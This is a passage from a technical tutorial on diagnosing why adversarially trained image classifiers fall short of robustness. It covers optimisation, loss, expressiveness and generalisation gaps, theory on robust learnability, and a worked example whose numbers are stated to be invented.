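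Frank also gives a bound for convex losses when $\eta$ can come arbitrarily close to 1/2 but equals it with probability zero. The bound implies that the error converges, but for cross-entropy it is below 1 only when the excess loss is less than about $5\times10^{-7}$. Frank leaves open whether these bounds are optimal, so better constants may be possible. All these bounds compare the model with unrestricted optima, so for a restricted family they don't separate a loss gap from an expressiveness gap.

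### A training run that stops short

If another member of the family has a lower adversarial training loss than $\hat g$, the run ended above the family's minimum loss by at least the difference. Easy ways to look for one are new random starts, longer runs, and starting from a model trained at a neighbouring budget. If the losses vary widely between starts, the optimisation gap is probably large. If they all agree, as they do in the three-point example, the cause is more likely the family or the loss, although all the runs could be stuck in the same way.

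A cleaner test uses a planted solution, meaning a network in the family that is known to fit the training labels. The experimenter takes any network in the family, relabels the training images with its predictions, and drops every image whose prediction an attack can change. If the attack hasn't missed any adversarial examples, the network has zero adversarial error on the remaining images, and scaling up its scores can make its adversarial cross-entropy arbitrarily small. The experimenter then trains the same architecture on these labels from random weights. If the run ends at a clearly positive training loss, optimisation is at fault, because neither the family nor the choice of loss prevents a perfect result. Success is less informative, since the real labels may be harder to fit.

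A weak training attack can also keep a model from reaching the optimum. If a stronger attack finds a much higher loss on the training images than the training attack did, the run minimized the loss under the weaker attack instead of the worst-case loss, and more training with the same attack may not help.

### Robustness that does not carry over

The generalisation gap is the easiest part to measure, because it only requires running the same strong attack on the training and test images. Training a second copy of the network on both sets can show whether missing data are the cause. If this copy becomes robust on both, the family and the training method can handle the test images, and the original network lacked the information they contain. This uses up the test set, so the final evaluation needs new images.

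A family can contain a perfectly robust classifier that a learner cannot identify from any amount of training data. Suppose there are three inputs, far apart and all labeled $+$, and three classifiers. Each classifier outputs $+$ everywhere except at one weak spot, and each weak spot lies within $\varepsilon$ of a different input. Only two of the inputs appear in the data distribution, with equal probability, so the classifier whose weak spot is near the third input has an adversarial risk of 0. A learner who has seen only one input can rule out one classifier but has to guess between the other two. If the guess is wrong, the chosen classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/2, even though its adversarial training error is 0.

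One more training example would settle this small case. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, combine ever larger versions of it into one family with a VC dimension of 1. No sample size is enough for a proper learner, which must output a member of the family, even though some member has zero adversarial risk. They also prove that an improper learner, which may output any classifier, can robustly learn every family with a finite VC dimension. In the small case, the majority vote of the three classifiers, which is outside the family, outputs $+$ everywhere because no two of them share a weak spot.

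The 2019 method sometimes needed a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension $D$. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) avoids this by training models robustly on random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote. If some model in the family has zero adversarial risk, the vote's adversarial risk on $n$ training examples is of order $D/n$, with high probability. However, the number of models trained must grow with the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as $2^{D+1}-1$. For some families, a learner that trains fewer models than this can fail however much data it has.

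Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that a similar vote achieves the best possible rates. It needs on the order of $D/\delta^2$ examples to come within $\delta$ of the family's best adversarial risk, or $D/\delta$ if that best risk is 0. Ordinary learning has the same rates, so robustness requires no more data in the worst case, apart from constant factors. On specific distributions, however, robust learning can require much more data than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues recount a result for Gaussian data in which ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples and robust learning needs at least about $\sqrt d/\log d$.

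None of this shows that ordinary networks have such hidden weak spots. The positive results are also too loose to predict a network's error, because the VC dimension of a network with millions of parameters far exceeds CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. But they do suggest training several networks on random halves of the data and attacking their majority vote. If the vote is clearly more robust on new images than its members, their weak spots differ, and part of the generalisation gap comes from relying on one model. The attack has to target the whole vote, for the same reason as with mixtures.

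Fitting noise also creates a generalisation gap. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove for squared loss that the adversarial risk on new data exceeds the adversarial training risk by at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+\Lambda\varepsilon\big)^2,$$

where $\hat R_0$ is the clean training error and $\Lambda$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. With $\sigma=0.2$, $\hat R_0=0.01$, $\Lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the gap is at least 0.0175. This is a partial answer to a question that Bubeck and Sellke left open, namely how their law relates to adversarial test error. But the bound gets weaker as $\Lambda$ grows, so it doesn't show that steeper models generalise worse.

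### A worked diagnosis

All the numbers in this example are invented. A two-class problem has 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images, and the unrestricted optimum on the training set is 4%. A network trained with PGD and cross-entropy has an adversarial error of 17% on the training images and 29% on the test images, so the total gap is 25 percentage points. Further experiments, all evaluated with the same strong attack, give these results:

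| Model | Adversarial cross-entropy, training | Adversarial error, training | Adversarial error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.42 | 17% | 29% |
| Best of ten longer runs | 0.36 | 12% | 28% |
| That model, retrained with the margin loss | 0.41 | 9% | 28% |
| Network twice as wide, best of ten longer runs | 0.28 | 6% | 28% |

Using the best of the ten runs as an estimate of $g_s$ gives an optimisation gap of $17-12=5$ points. Retraining with the margin loss lowers the error from 12% to 9% while raising the cross-entropy, as expected from a loss gap, so the loss gap is $12-9=3$ points. The restricted optimum therefore has an error of at most 9%, and expressiveness accounts for at most $9-4=5$ points. The remaining $29-17=12$ points are due to generalisation.

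The estimated size of each part could still change. An eleventh run with a lower cross-entropy would change the split between optimisation and loss, and finding a better member of the original family would shift points from expressiveness to loss. The wider network's 6% suggests that some of the 5 points come from expressiveness, but that network may just have been easier to train.

The test errors are more useful for deciding what to do next. The sampling error on 2,000 images is about 1 point, so none of the three changes has clearly improved robustness on new images. Retraining the best of the ten longer runs with the margin loss cut its training error from 12% to 9% but left its test error at 28%, so its generalisation gap widened from 16 to 19 points. Repeating the original run on half of the training images raised the test error from 29% to 34%, so the team should collect more data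 before it trains a wider network.
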